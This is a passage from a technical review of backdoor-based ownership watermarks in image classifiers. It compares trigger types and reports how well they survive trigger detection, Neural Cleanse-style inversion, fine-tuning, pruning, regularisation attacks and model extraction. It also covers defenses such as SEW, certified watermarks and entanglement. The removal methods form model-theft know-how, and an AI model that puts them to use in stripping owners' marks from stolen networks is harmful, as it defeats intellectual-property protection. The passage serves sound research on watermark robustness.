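*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes triggers by removing fine detail from photographs, much as JPEG compression does. The owner divides each photograph into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies, and rounds the strength of each frequency to a multiple of a fixed number. This rounding removes many of the weak, high frequencies. The owner then converts the result back into a picture and gives all the compressed photographs the same target label.

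The changes are very small. Yang, Zhou and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 correspond to a typical difference between trigger and original of about 2 brightness steps out of 255, compared with about 4 for the blind watermark, 12 for a text mark and 17 for noise. Averages like these understate how conspicuous a logo is, because its changes are concentrated in a few pixels.

A trigger that closely resembles the original image can still fail a filter. The thief doesn't have the original for comparison, but could check whether the image's frequency coefficients cluster at multiples of the same numbers. Customers' JPEG files would show this pattern too, which makes the triggers somewhat harder to single out. The owner also faces a risk, because a customer who compresses a photograph in nearly the same way may get the target label by accident. On CIFAR-10, the marked network gave that label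 to 19% of photographs compressed as WebP and 14.5% of those compressed as JPEG 2000. An unmarked network gave it to about 9.5% of triggers.

A thief can also avoid having to recognise triggers by altering every query slightly, such as by cropping, blurring or compressing it. In tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, noise triggers survived cropping and rotation but failed after JPEG compression or added noise. Of the ten alterations tested on their own triggers on CIFAR-10, WebP compression lowered trigger accuracy the most, to 88.6%. Without training on altered images, the accuracy would have been only 55.8%.

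Composite pictures are conspicuous to a person, but general anomaly detectors may miss them. Yang and colleagues tested DeepTracer's four-photograph triggers against two such detectors. Local Outlier Factor flags images in unusually sparse regions of the data, and Isolation Forest flags images that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The detectors caught at most 38% of the triggers, and trigger accuracy stayed above 66%. A thief who knew the design should be able to find the triggers much more easily by looking for the straight seams between the four photographs.

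### Searching the network for a mark

Trigger inversion uses the network's own gradients to reconstruct a mark. The thief chooses a possible target label z and looks for a small mark that makes the network give this label to many different photographs. With a pattern p and a mask M that determines where the pattern appears, the search minimises

$$\sum_x L\big(F_\theta((1-M)\odot x + M\odot p),\, z\big) + \mu\,|M|$$

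The first term rewards marks that produce the label z, the second penalises large ones, and μ sets the balance. The weights θ stay fixed. The thief doesn't know the target label, so they repeat the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller mark than the others, it is probably the target. Neural Cleanse, a method for finding malicious backdoors, works this way.

The search suits logos and fixed noise because the same mark has to work on every photograph. A hundred abstract images with random labels share no such mark. Pasting part of one onto a photograph of a car may have no effect, and their labels are spread across classes. Relabelled training images offer even less to find because the owner has added nothing to them.

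Lee and colleagues therefore designed a broader search that a thief could run if they knew which scheme the owner used. For each class, the thief trains an autoencoder to produce images that resemble that scheme's triggers and receive that class's label. To look for abstract triggers, for example, the thief starts from other abstract images. Training took 3 to 12 minutes per class. The autoencoders imitated noise triggers well but did poorly on text marks, which have a more intricate structure. When the triggers are memorised images, this search may only find new pictures that the network happens to mislabel, unrelated to the owner's secret ones.

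### Many marks can activate the same watermark

Inversion often finds a pattern other than the original trigger, even when that trigger is a simple logo. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) needed a backdoor that responds to only one mark so that they could test methods for highlighting the pixels behind a network's answer. They watermarked a CIFAR-10 network using a white 3 × 3 square in one corner as the trigger, then ran three inversion methods from 1,000 random starting points each.

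They kept the marks whose loss was less than 1.5 times the original's, so each worked nearly as well as the original or better. Depending on the method, only 42%, 19% or 10% of these overlapped substantially with the real square. On traffic signs, 83% to 90% did, but under a more lenient definition of overlap.

Some of the other marks may have little to do with the watermark, because small patterns can also push a network without a watermark towards a class. A mark in the wrong place does little to help the thief recognise the owner's queries, but it may still help the thief erase the watermark.

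Ya and colleagues then tried to make the network respond only to the original square. At each training step, they searched for a mark that worked as a trigger but hardly overlapped with the square, and trained the network to give images with that mark their true labels. Afterwards, all the marks found by two of the three inversion methods overlapped with the square, as did 83% of those found by the third. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to 78.3%, although it was 87.8% with a 5 × 5 square. Ya and colleagues accept this loss because they use their networks only to test other methods, but few owners could accept it in a product.

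### Narrowing the response to the exact mark

Qiu and colleagues reduce the number of working substitutes at a much lower cost. They call the precision of the network's response *specificity* and measure it by adding random noise to the triggers. Starting from zero, they adjust the noise's standard deviation σ by

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(F_{z}(t_i+\epsilon_i)-\max_{j\ne z}F_j(t_i+\epsilon_i)\Big)$$

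where t₁ to tₙ are the triggers, εᵢ is noise with standard deviation σ, F_j is the probability of class j, z is the target label and η is the step size. The noise grows as long as the target label leads and settles where another class draws level. A low final σ means that the network responds only to triggers very close to the originals.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
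| Noise | 0.368 | 0.372 | 0.171 |
| Content | 0.351 | 0.318 | 0.133 |
| Unrelated | 0.270 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Frontier stitching | 0.224 | 0.216 | 0.137 |
| Relabelled training images | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Abstract art | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.064 |
| Hidden signature | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.091 |
| Random patch, ordinary training | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.135 |
| Random patch, SEW | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

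On CIFAR-10, triggers with a bold shared mark tolerate about five times as much noise as memorised abstract images. The hidden signature is also a shared mark, but it is so faint that a little noise masks it.

SEW, Qiu and colleagues' own scheme, stamps a random 6 × 6 patch on 100 photographs and gives them the target label. It also trains on an equal number of near misses, which have noise added to the patch. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the near misses were so similar to the triggers that trigger accuracy fell to 53%, and at 1.0 they were so different that σ fell only to 0.213. SEW sets the level automatically, using the amount of noise at which the classifier begins to label ordinary photographs differently. On CIFAR-10, trigger accuracy stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy was 92.79%, compared with 93.03% for the same patch without near misses.

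Neural Cleanse could recover a usable mark from the network watermarked with an ordinary patch. From the SEW network, it recovered patterns that looked almost the same as those from an unmarked network. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing how much noise triggers and ordinary photographs can tolerate. With the ordinary patch, the figures were 0.357 for triggers and 0.067 for photographs, so the watermark was unusually easy to find. With SEW, they were 0.036 and 0.065, so the natural features of a class are easier to find than the patch.

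They also calculate how much the space of possible substitutes shrinks. The patch has 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 colour values, and the volume of a ball in 108 dimensions grows with the 108th power of its radius. Reducing the radius by a factor of almost ten therefore reduces the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁷. This number means less than it seems to, because it covers only patterns close to the original patch, and many of the marks that Ya and colleagues found were in other parts of the image.

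Specificity alone does not protect a watermark either. Qiu and colleagues tested a scheme that adds a different invisible mark to each image, and its σ of 0.037 on CIFAR-10 was almost as low as SEW's. An inversion-based removal attack cut that scheme's trigger accuracy to about 4%, while SEW kept 99%.

If a watermark responds only to precise triggers, a thief can also disrupt the owner's queries more easily. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every incoming image would lower SEW's trigger accuracy from 100% to 15%, but it would also lower clean accuracy from 93% to 63%.

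## Which triggers survive fine-tuning and pruning?

A thief who holds the weights may be able to remove the watermark without recognising the triggers, by training the network further on clean images or deleting part of it. The thief can measure clean accuracy but not trigger accuracy, and can change the network only so far before the drop in clean accuracy makes it lose its value.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

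Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 55 networks from their accuracy comparison. They gave the thief half of the test images, plus images from another dataset labelled with the stolen network's predictions. For CIFAR-10, the extra images came from CIFAR-100, and the thief trained for ten epochs.

They also tested a thief who knows the owner's scheme. This thief makes imitation triggers with the same autoencoders they used in their trigger search, gives each one a random label other than the one the network returns, and adds them to the training data.

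The table shows the remaining trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10. The thresholds come from Lukas and colleagues, who made 100 trigger sets for each scheme, tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks, and chose the score that an unmarked network would exceed 5% of the time.

| Trigger | After ordinary fine-tuning | After informed fine-tuning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 99.1% | 17.3% | 14.9% |
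| Noise | 99.1% | 3.8% | 48.7% |
| Abstract art | 60.0% | 54.0% | 15.0% |
| Content | 24.5% | 26.9% | 7.2% |
| Frontier stitching (adversarial) | 24.0% | 12.0% | 53.3% |
| Encoder | 20.0% | 20.6% | not measured |
| Hidden signature | 3.9% | 8.0% | not measured |
| Relabelled training images | 1.0% | 2.0% | not measured |

Content triggers and frontier stitching both ended near 24%, but only the content triggers would still identify the copy, because unmarked networks match about half of frontier stitching's true labels. The thresholds come from a different network architecture, so close cases such as 17.3% against 14.9% are uncertain.

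The ranking changes on other datasets, but unrelated triggers kept at least 92% on all five, and relabelled training images never kept more than 6%. Noise triggers kept 94% on CIFAR-100 but only 6% on MNIST and 0.4% on TinyImageNet.

A likely reason is that clean data conflicts with some triggers but not others. If the owner labels one photograph of a dog "cat", training on correctly labelled photographs of other dogs pushes the model's answer for that photograph back towards "dog". Exponential weighting, which Namba and Sakuma designed to protect such triggers, didn't prevent this. Clean photographs don't push the model's answers for images from an unrelated class back in the same way.

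The thief's extra images may also have helped preserve the unrelated triggers, because the images' labels came from the marked network. On traffic signs, 99.8% of unrelated triggers still worked after the informed attack. When Lee and colleagues repeated the attack without the extra images, 0% still worked, and clean accuracy did not fall.

Knowing the scheme helped the thief most against noise and unrelated triggers, because the network had learned a shared rule for each type. Training on imitations could undo that rule for the real triggers too. The network had memorised the abstract images one by one, so training on other abstract images hardly affected them. Content triggers also share a rule, but the autoencoders imitated text poorly. On traffic signs, 54% of content triggers still worked after the informed attack, compared with 0.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

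### Pruning

Pruning did much less damage in the same study. Lee and colleagues deleted the smallest 5% to 80% of weights and reported the lowest trigger accuracy among pruned models that lost less than five points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that accuracy was at least 99% for every kind of trigger in the table above. On TinyImageNet, it fell to 4% for relabelled training images and 41% for frontier stitching, but stayed at 99% or more for content and noise triggers.

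An informed thief could instead delete the weights that reacted most differently to imitation triggers and ordinary images. After this pruning, at least 90% of each kind of trigger in the table still worked on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, fewer than 1% of noise and unrelated triggers still worked, but pruning networks with unrelated triggers also tended to reduce clean accuracy noticeably.

These tests are weak evidence about pruning in general, because Lee and colleagues deleted weights only from fully connected layers. A ResNet has just one such layer, at the end, and it holds a tiny share of the weights. If the watermark lies mostly in the convolutional layers, this kind of pruning leaves most of it intact.

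Hu and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons in watermarked networks using adversarial neuron pruning, which targets neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances. On CIFAR-10, they still detected the watermark in 95% of the networks marked with abstract art, but in none of those marked with logos. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 45% and 0%. The same amount of pruning left a CIFAR-100 network marked with their own scheme, TOPMark, with an accuracy of only 14.9%, too low to be useful to a thief.

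### Stronger removal attacks

Shafieinejad and colleagues combined fine-tuning with regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The thief first trains with the penalty until the watermark is gone, which also lowers accuracy on clean images, and then trains without the penalty to restore that accuracy.

The attack was tested on content, noise and abstract triggers. By the paper's measure, it left trigger accuracy at most 1.4 percentage points above chance on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the attack took 20 to 33 minutes, compared with 112 to 178 minutes to train the marked networks. Limiting the loss of clean accuracy to one percentage point or less took 123 to 190 minutes, so a thief who wanted a network with nearly all its clean accuracy saved little or no computing time compared with training one.

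The experiment also gave the thief an unrealistic advantage, because Shafieinejad and colleagues used the trigger accuracy to decide when to stop regularising. They did propose using a small classifier to tell whether a network still carries a watermark. For MNIST, they trained it on features such as first-layer weights from 294 marked and unmarked networks, and it correctly classified 33 others. But a thief would have to train hundreds of accurate networks to use this method, and someone able to do that would have little need to steal one.

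In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Bansal, Chiang and colleagues had difficulty removing watermarks as completely as Shafieinejad and colleagues had. They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with content triggers for 50 passes, using the marked network's answers as labels. When they trained on the full list of probabilities, 81% of the triggers still worked. With only the top label, 30% did, and with regularisation and a much higher learning rate, 8% did. Training on the full probabilities probably preserves more of the marked network's behaviour, including the watermark.

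Lukas and colleagues tested a much wider range of attacks on eleven schemes, seven of which use trigger images chosen by the owner. An attack succeeded if it brought the watermark below its threshold and lowered clean accuracy by at most five points. Both the owner and the thief could choose the best of several settings.

No scheme withstood every attack. The thief could remove any of the watermarks while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most three on ImageNet. Attacks that modify the stolen network were enough to remove every watermark except the entangled watermark on ImageNet. The thief had a third of the training data for these attacks.

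Individual attacks were less reliable. The regularisation attack removed abstract triggers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it removed content triggers and frontier stitching only on CIFAR-10. It did not remove noise or unrelated triggers on either dataset, although Shafieinejad and colleagues had removed noise triggers with it. Another attack shifts each convolutional filter against the layer's average, adds a little noise and then fine-tunes the model. It removed unrelated and abstract triggers on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

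The finding that no scheme is robust means that at least one attack defeats each scheme, but a thief may not know which attack to use. On CIFAR-10, abstract triggers took almost no time to remove, while unrelated and entangled triggers took the longest. Suitable data is harder to get than computing power, whose cost is unlikely to deter anyone. Lukas and colleagues estimate that training an ImageNet network from scratch costs about $43 in rented processor time.

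### Restoring a weakened watermark

A watermark that no longer appears in a network's outputs may still be recoverable. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* tests this on the ResNet-18 and ViT-S (a small vision transformer) networks from its accuracy comparison. These networks combine four kinds of trigger (noise, text, unrelated house numbers and gradient-sign perturbations) with five embedding methods. The trigger labels are either all "airplane" or spread over several classes.

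The researchers used ROWBACK and entanglement only on ResNet-18, and entanglement only with a single label, leaving 60 marked networks. They trained each network on 70% of the remaining CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned it on the other 30% for 50 passes, at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.

Fine-tuning lowered trigger accuracy for all five embedding methods, and no method was consistently best. ROWBACK's watermarks usually declined the most. Accuracy on noise triggers fluctuated widely even at the lowest rate. Triggers with a single label usually survived better than those with several, especially in the transformer. The researchers suggest that using several labels takes up more of the network's capacity and leaves fewer examples per label.

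They then retrained the fine-tuned networks for 30 passes on the original 70% of the data, without any triggers. In networks fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate, retraining raised trigger accuracy for noise, unrelated and gradient-sign triggers with every embedding method and in both architectures. Accuracy on noise triggers sometimes returned to 100%. In ResNet-18, accuracy on unrelated triggers recovered after fine-tuning at any of the three rates, but it swung between high and low values after the two higher rates. Text triggers recovered least, and retraining sometimes lowered their accuracy.

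Retraining on the original clean images can restore a watermark after fine-tuning. The original training found weights that fit both the clean images and the triggers. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from that point, but perhaps not out of the surrounding basin, the region from which training leads back to the same low point in the loss. Retraining then moves the weights back, and the triggers work again. If fine-tuning has moved the weights too far, retraining may reach different weights that fit only the clean images.

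The researchers plotted the weights' path for networks fine-tuned at the lowest rate. The path turned sharply when retraining began, and in most cases headed towards a lower loss on the triggers. The plots compress millions of weights into two dimensions and place the earlier points inaccurately, so they offer only rough support for this explanation.

The difference between unrelated and text triggers fits the earlier results. House numbers share few features with CIFAR-10 photographs, so fine-tuning may leave the network's response to them largely intact. A car image with text added keeps most of its car features, and both fine-tuning and retraining push its predicted label back towards "automobile".

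To use this as evidence, the owner must be able to retrain the suspect model, through a service that lets customers fine-tune it or with a neutral third party. The researchers argue that only a marked network's trigger accuracy would rise. This claim needs testing on unmarked networks, particularly when all the triggers share one label. How often an unmarked network predicts "airplane" could also fluctuate during retraining, so an owner who picked the moment of highest trigger accuracy would raise the risk of a false alarm.

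Owners who let a customer fine-tune a model can also try to limit the damage to the watermark. The researchers added one batch of original training images after every two batches of new ones. In ResNet-18, this helped noise and unrelated triggers, as well as entangled watermarks with all four kinds of trigger. It didn't help the transformer, whose trigger accuracy sometimes fell even faster.

### Why did one study detect only 20% after fine-tuning?

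Hu and colleagues call out-of-distribution triggers fragile. On CIFAR-10, they detected the abstract-art watermark in only 20% of fine-tuned networks and the logo watermark in 5%. This seems to contradict the 99% that Lee and colleagues found for unrelated triggers.

The results conflict partly because they come from different triggers. The 99% is for images from one foreign class with a shared label, whereas the 20% is for abstract images with random labels. Lee and colleagues found 60% for abstract triggers and 24.5% for content triggers, so abstract art scored higher than logos in both studies.

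The two studies also measure different things. Lee and colleagues report the share of triggers that still work. Hu and colleagues trained 20 marked and 20 unmarked networks per scheme and set a threshold for matched triggers that at most one unmarked network exceeded. Their detection rate is the share of the 20 marked networks that still exceeded it after fine-tuning. A weakened watermark can therefore have a detection rate of 100%, for example if every fine-tuned marked network matches 25 of 100 triggers and no unmarked network matches more than 12.

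But the difference in measures makes the conflict larger. An abstract-art network that still matched 60% of its triggers would easily pass a threshold of about 15%. Most of the networks that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned must therefore have matched about as few triggers as unmarked networks do, which suggests that their fine-tuning was more destructive.

Their own fine-pruning tests support this. Fine-pruning deletes the 40% of filters with the lowest activation in one late layer and then fine-tunes the network. Afterwards, they still detected the abstract-art and logo watermarks in 100% of networks on all three image datasets. If fine-tuning on clean data always erased these triggers, fine-pruning should have erased them too.

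Judging by clean accuracy, the two attacks differed a lot. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of TOPMark networks fell from 75.6% to 68.8% after fine-tuning but only to 75.3% after fine-pruning. Lee and colleagues and Lukas and colleagues would both have counted a 6.8-point loss as a failed attack, since they set the limit at five points. Strong fine-tuning doesn't always lower accuracy this much, though. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with rotated photographs, 60 passes lowered the clean accuracy of the network with random labels by only 0.7 points.

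Hu and colleagues also gave the thief different data, 20% of the original training images and none of the foreign images that may have preserved some of the watermarks in the other study.

Whether a watermark survives fine-tuning can also depend on the learning rate. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023), Gan, Li and colleagues point out that many watermarks thought to survive fine-tuning were tested with small learning rates. They start at 0.05 and halve the rate every five epochs, so that the weights first move far and then settle where accuracy on clean images is good.

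The source of the trigger images explains less about their survival than Hu and colleagues suggest. Their rotated photographs were in-distribution by their own definition, yet fine-tuning reduced trigger accuracy from 92.3% to 16.1% with random labels and from 95.5% to 10.1% with one wrong label. Unmarked networks scored 9.2%. But they detected the class-feature watermark, whose triggers come from outside the task, in every fine-tuned network on all three datasets. That scheme trains the network to represent its triggers more like task images, which may matter more than where the triggers come from.

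### What the disjoint-support proposition proves

Hu and colleagues argue theoretically that, when triggers never occur among clean images, some internal representation is as good as any other for the task but retains no information about the watermark.

The proposition shows that such a representation exists, but not that fine-tuning will find it. S(x) = x, which leaves the image unchanged, also satisfies the proposition's condition. It is equally good for the task and keeps all the information about the watermark. The proposition therefore doesn't determine which representation a thief will end up with.

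Fine-tuning also starts from the marked weights and reduces the loss on clean images. That loss doesn't depend on the network's outputs for the triggers, so it doesn't directly reward erasing the watermark. Fine-tuning may still stop the triggers from working, because the network uses the same weights for them and for the task, but that depends on the network and the training, which the proposition leaves out.

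The experimental results don't match the proposition's condition either. In Lee and colleagues' tests, relabelled training images were among the most fragile triggers, even though the proposition doesn't apply to them because they are part of the clean data. Unrelated images, which it does cover, were the most durable overall.

There is a further problem when all the triggers share one target label. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty, or entropy H, of either quantity, and a constant label has none:

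$$I(S(X_w);Y_w)\le H(Y_w)=0$$

The proposition's measure of watermark information is therefore zero by definition, even in a network that gives the target label for every trigger, so it can't be used to distinguish an intact logo watermark from an erased one.

### Certified watermarks

Bansal and colleagues offer a guarantee instead of relying on tests against known attacks. They add random noise to the weights while the network learns the triggers, so that the triggers work across a region of weights.

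To check ownership, they make many copies of the suspect network, add fresh Gaussian noise to every weight of each copy, and take the median trigger accuracy. Let m(θ) be this median for weights θ, and let q_p(θ) be the trigger accuracy below which a share p of the noisy copies fall. If a thief changes the weights by δ, then

$$m(\theta+\delta)\ge q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta)\qquad\text{whenever }\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\epsilon$$

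where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ε is the certified distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ and ε are both 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The median after the attack can then be no lower than the 16th percentile before it, whatever method the thief uses. In practice, the owner estimates that percentile from 10,000 noisy copies.

On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed trigger accuracy depended much more on the distance than on the kind of trigger image. It was 100% for content, noise and unrelated triggers up to a distance of 0.6. At a distance of 1 it was 51%, 47% and 35% respectively, and at 1.2 it was 5% or less for all three.

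Ordinary fine-tuning soon moves the weights out of this region. One pass over the data moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001, and by about 20 at 0.001. At either rate, a thief therefore exceeds the certified distance of 1 within the first half of a pass, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The distance between the old and new weights is also a poor measure of how much a network's behavior has changed. When Bansal and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to the weights, a distance of 1.8 was enough to reduce clean accuracy to 8.4%. Fine-tuning can move the weights much farther and still leave a working classifier, because it moves them in directions that preserve accuracy on the task.

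The ownership check also requires access to the suspect model's weights. With that access, content triggers on CIFAR-10 still scored 100% after 50 passes of fine-tuning at either rate. When the owner could see only the labels, these triggers scored 9.4% at the lower rate and 10.9% at the higher one, worse than the 17.2% and 14.1% for ordinary content triggers. Training with noise also lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

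Hu and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. They detected certified watermarks in all the fine-tuned networks when they had the weights, but in 45% when they had only the networks' outputs.

### Training against harmful weight changes

Gan and colleagues studied why small weight changes erase a watermark. In one CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuning removed the watermark by moving the weights a distance equal to 14% of their overall size. A move of 3% in the most harmful direction brought trigger accuracy close to zero while clean accuracy stayed high. Many accurate networks without the watermark therefore lie close to the stolen one.

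Their method, adversarial parametric perturbation, finds such a network at each training step and teaches it the triggers again. With clean data D_c and triggers D_w, it solves

$$\min_\theta\Big[L(\theta,D_c)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert}L(\theta+\delta,D_w)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change δ that does the most harm to the watermark, and the outer minimisation lowers the trigger loss despite that change. Solving the inner problem exactly is too hard, so Gan and colleagues take a single step along the gradient:

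$$\delta=\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta,D_w)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta,D_w)\rVert}$$

This resembles how an owner makes an adversarial example, except that it changes the weights instead of the image. For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.02, so the change is 2% of the weights' overall size.

The method didn't work at first because of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch. A batch of only stamped photographs had quite different averages from a clean batch, so the owner was protecting the watermark under conditions that would not apply when a thief fine-tuned on clean images. Gan and colleagues solved this by using the clean batch's statistics to rescale the triggers as well.

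They report that this made watermarks with content, noise and unrelated triggers harder to remove. The tests in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* support this claim mainly for the vision transformer, where the method preserved trigger accuracy well at the lowest learning rate, and retraining on the original data clearly restored the watermark after fine-tuning at any of the three rates. In ResNet-18, the method had no consistent advantage over the others.

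## Which triggers pass to a model trained on the original's answers?

A copy made by model extraction starts from random weights, so it can learn the trigger behaviour only if the original's answers to the thief's queries reveal it. Fine-tuning and pruning, by contrast, change weights that already carry the watermark. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 99% of noise triggers still worked after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 4% worked in a copy.

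Retraining doesn't seem to restore a lost watermark in an extracted copy either. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* retrained extracted copies for 30 passes on the original training images, which had restored many watermarks in fine-tuned networks, but the copies' trigger accuracy did not improve. An extracted copy never had the original's weights, so it can't move back towards them as a fine-tuned network can.

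### Results by kind of trigger

Lee and colleagues gave the thief the same data as in their fine-tuning tests and trained a copy with the same architecture as the original. The informed thief again added imitation triggers with random labels. The table shows trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Marked network | Copy | Informed thief's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100% | 95.3% | 9.0% |
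| Entangled | 15.5% | 52.0% | 37.6% |
| Abstract art | 100% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Encoder | 99.2% | 12.6% | 13.2% |
| Frontier stitching (adversarial) | 100% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Noise | 100% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Hidden signature | 99.6% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Content | 100% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Relabelled training images | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The 24% for abstract art is low, but it would still identify the copy because Lukas and colleagues' threshold for these triggers is 15%. Unrelated networks match half of the frontier-stitching triggers, far more than the copy's 8%.

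The ranking varies by dataset. On MNIST, 83% of content triggers worked in the copy, and on traffic signs, 59% of noise triggers did. The copies of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks lost so much clean accuracy that they are weak evidence of which triggers would work in a useful stolen copy.

The entangled result is hard to interpret because the marked network had barely learned its triggers, and copying alone shouldn't strengthen a watermark. Yang and colleagues saw a similar increase with an entangled CIFAR-10 network. Trigger accuracy was 19% in the original and 80% in one of its copies, which had a clean accuracy of only 54%. Perhaps such copies confuse the source class with the target class, and so give the target label whether or not the picture carries the mark. Copying an unmarked network with the same queries would show how many matches come from this confusion.

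*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* tests entanglement more cleanly, since all its single-label entangled networks learned their triggers fully. The thief knew the architecture, queried the original network with its training images and received only the top label for each. All the triggers had the target label "airplane". The table shows trigger accuracy in the copies.

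| Network and training method | Noise | Text | Unrelated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | | | | |
| Ordinary joint training | 0% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Averaging over randomly altered weights | 0% | 4.5% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| Training against harmful weight changes | 0% | 3.5% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROWBACK, layer by layer | 0% | 6.5% | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Entanglement | 65.5% | 8.5% | 69.0% | 65.0% |
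| **ViT-S** | | | | |
| Ordinary joint training | 4.5% | 4.0% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Averaging over randomly altered weights | 30.0% | 3.0% | 87.5% | 38.5% |
| Training against harmful weight changes | 47.0% | 7.5% | 96.5% | 73.5% |

On ResNet-18, entanglement made a large difference for every trigger except text. On the vision transformer, 96.5% of the unrelated triggers passed to the copy without entanglement when the original was trained against harmful weight changes. It isn't clear why this training helps, since the copy starts from new weights. It may make the original respond to a wider range of images around each trigger, so that more of this response shows in its ordinary answers.

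Some of the lower scores may be due to chance. The 18% for unrelated triggers after ordinary training is close to the score of Yang and colleagues' unmarked network. But chance is unlikely to explain the 96.5%, because the copy of the ordinarily trained transformer matched only 27.5% of triggers of the same kind with the same label.

### How can the thief copy a response without querying the triggers?

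Xu and colleagues suggest that triggers pass to a copy through the original's answers to ordinary images that resemble them. A network that learns to give the target label to a trigger also assigns that label a slightly higher probability for similar ordinary images. They observed this in a CIFAR-10 network marked with MEA-Defender, the scheme that combines photographs from two classes. If the target label is "bird", for example, the marked network might give a photograph of a car 90% for "automobile" and 6% for "bird", where an unmarked network would give "bird" 1%. A copy trained on many such answers learns that "bird" becomes more likely as images become more like the triggers, so it may answer "bird" when the owner sends it a real trigger.

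Xu and colleagues' own scheme, Neural Honeytrace, supports this explanation. It changes the answers the service returns without changing the original network's weights. An answer shifts further towards the target class the more closely the query's internal features resemble those of stored composite images. The service also replaces some answers at random, more often when the resemblance is closer. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on these answers gave the target label for 65% of the triggers, so answers can carry a watermark even when the original network was never trained on one.

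If this explanation is right, less should also pass to the copy when the service returns only the top label, because a rise from 1% to 6% is then invisible. Xu and colleagues found that returning only the top label reduced trigger accuracy in copies from 62% to 41% for MEA-Defender and from 40% to 9% for entangled watermarks. A thief who receives probabilities can get a similar effect by querying several altered versions of each image and averaging the answers. This reduced trigger accuracy to 16% and 2%, respectively, and lowered the copies' clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

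A single label can reveal something about a watermark when the task doesn't determine the answer, although Hu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both argue that one label can't hold a watermark. For example, CIFAR-10 has no correct label for an apple, so the label that a marked network gives to an apple can reflect its watermark. The same is true of ordinary images close to a decision boundary.

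### Why unrelated images often do better than marked photographs

As in fine-tuning, training on ordinary photographs makes marked ones less likely to work as triggers. The thief's queries include many plain cars but none with "TEST" on them, so the copy learns to label cars "automobile" and sees almost nothing that would teach it to label a stamped car "airplane". This would explain why content and noise triggers often score below the 10% expected from random guessing. A house number has no such competing label, so a slight tendency towards "airplane" may be enough to make the copy choose it.

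A shared target label probably helps too. Hu and colleagues distilled the two networks they had marked with rotated photographs from one class. The copy's trigger accuracy was 46.5% when all the triggers had the same wrong label, but 13.1% when their labels were random, not much above the 9.2% of an unmarked network. The copy can learn a general tendency towards one class more easily than 250 separate exceptions.

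Lee and colleagues' 95% for unrelated triggers may have a simpler cause. Elsewhere, their paper gives apples from CIFAR-100 as an example of unrelated images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and their thief's extra queries also came from CIFAR-100. If their triggers came from a CIFAR-100 class, the thief may have queried other pictures of that class and received the target label for them, in which case the copy would have learned the watermark directly. This can't explain the results for house numbers, since that thief queried only CIFAR-10 training images.

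Yang and colleagues also compare triggers on CIFAR-10, using Knockoff, an attack that selects queries from a large pool of images. The table shows trigger accuracy for an unmarked network and for copies trained on full probabilities or only on top labels.

| Trigger | Unmarked network | Copy, probabilities | Copy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 6.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Noise | 9.5% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
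| Abstract art | 9.7% | 43.8% | 25.2% |
| Unrelated | 18.6% | 56.9% | 47.2% |
| Entangled | 0.9% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| MEA-Defender | 2.0% | 92.2% | 36.2% |
| DeepTracer | 0% | 98.8% | 74.7% |

Even abstract images with different target labels passed to the copies well above chance, so a shared label helps but is not necessary. Unrelated images did better than MEA-Defender when the thief saw only labels.

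Yang and colleagues argue that copies forget watermarks because the original handles triggers separately from its task. But part of the abstract-art watermark reached the copies, even though Yang and colleagues' activation maps had shown this separation. Jia and colleagues' tiny network shows that a copy can lose a watermark completely, but not that every watermark without entanglement will be lost. Entanglement doesn't always prevent the loss either, as the 8.5% for text triggers shows.

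### Results for entangled and composite triggers

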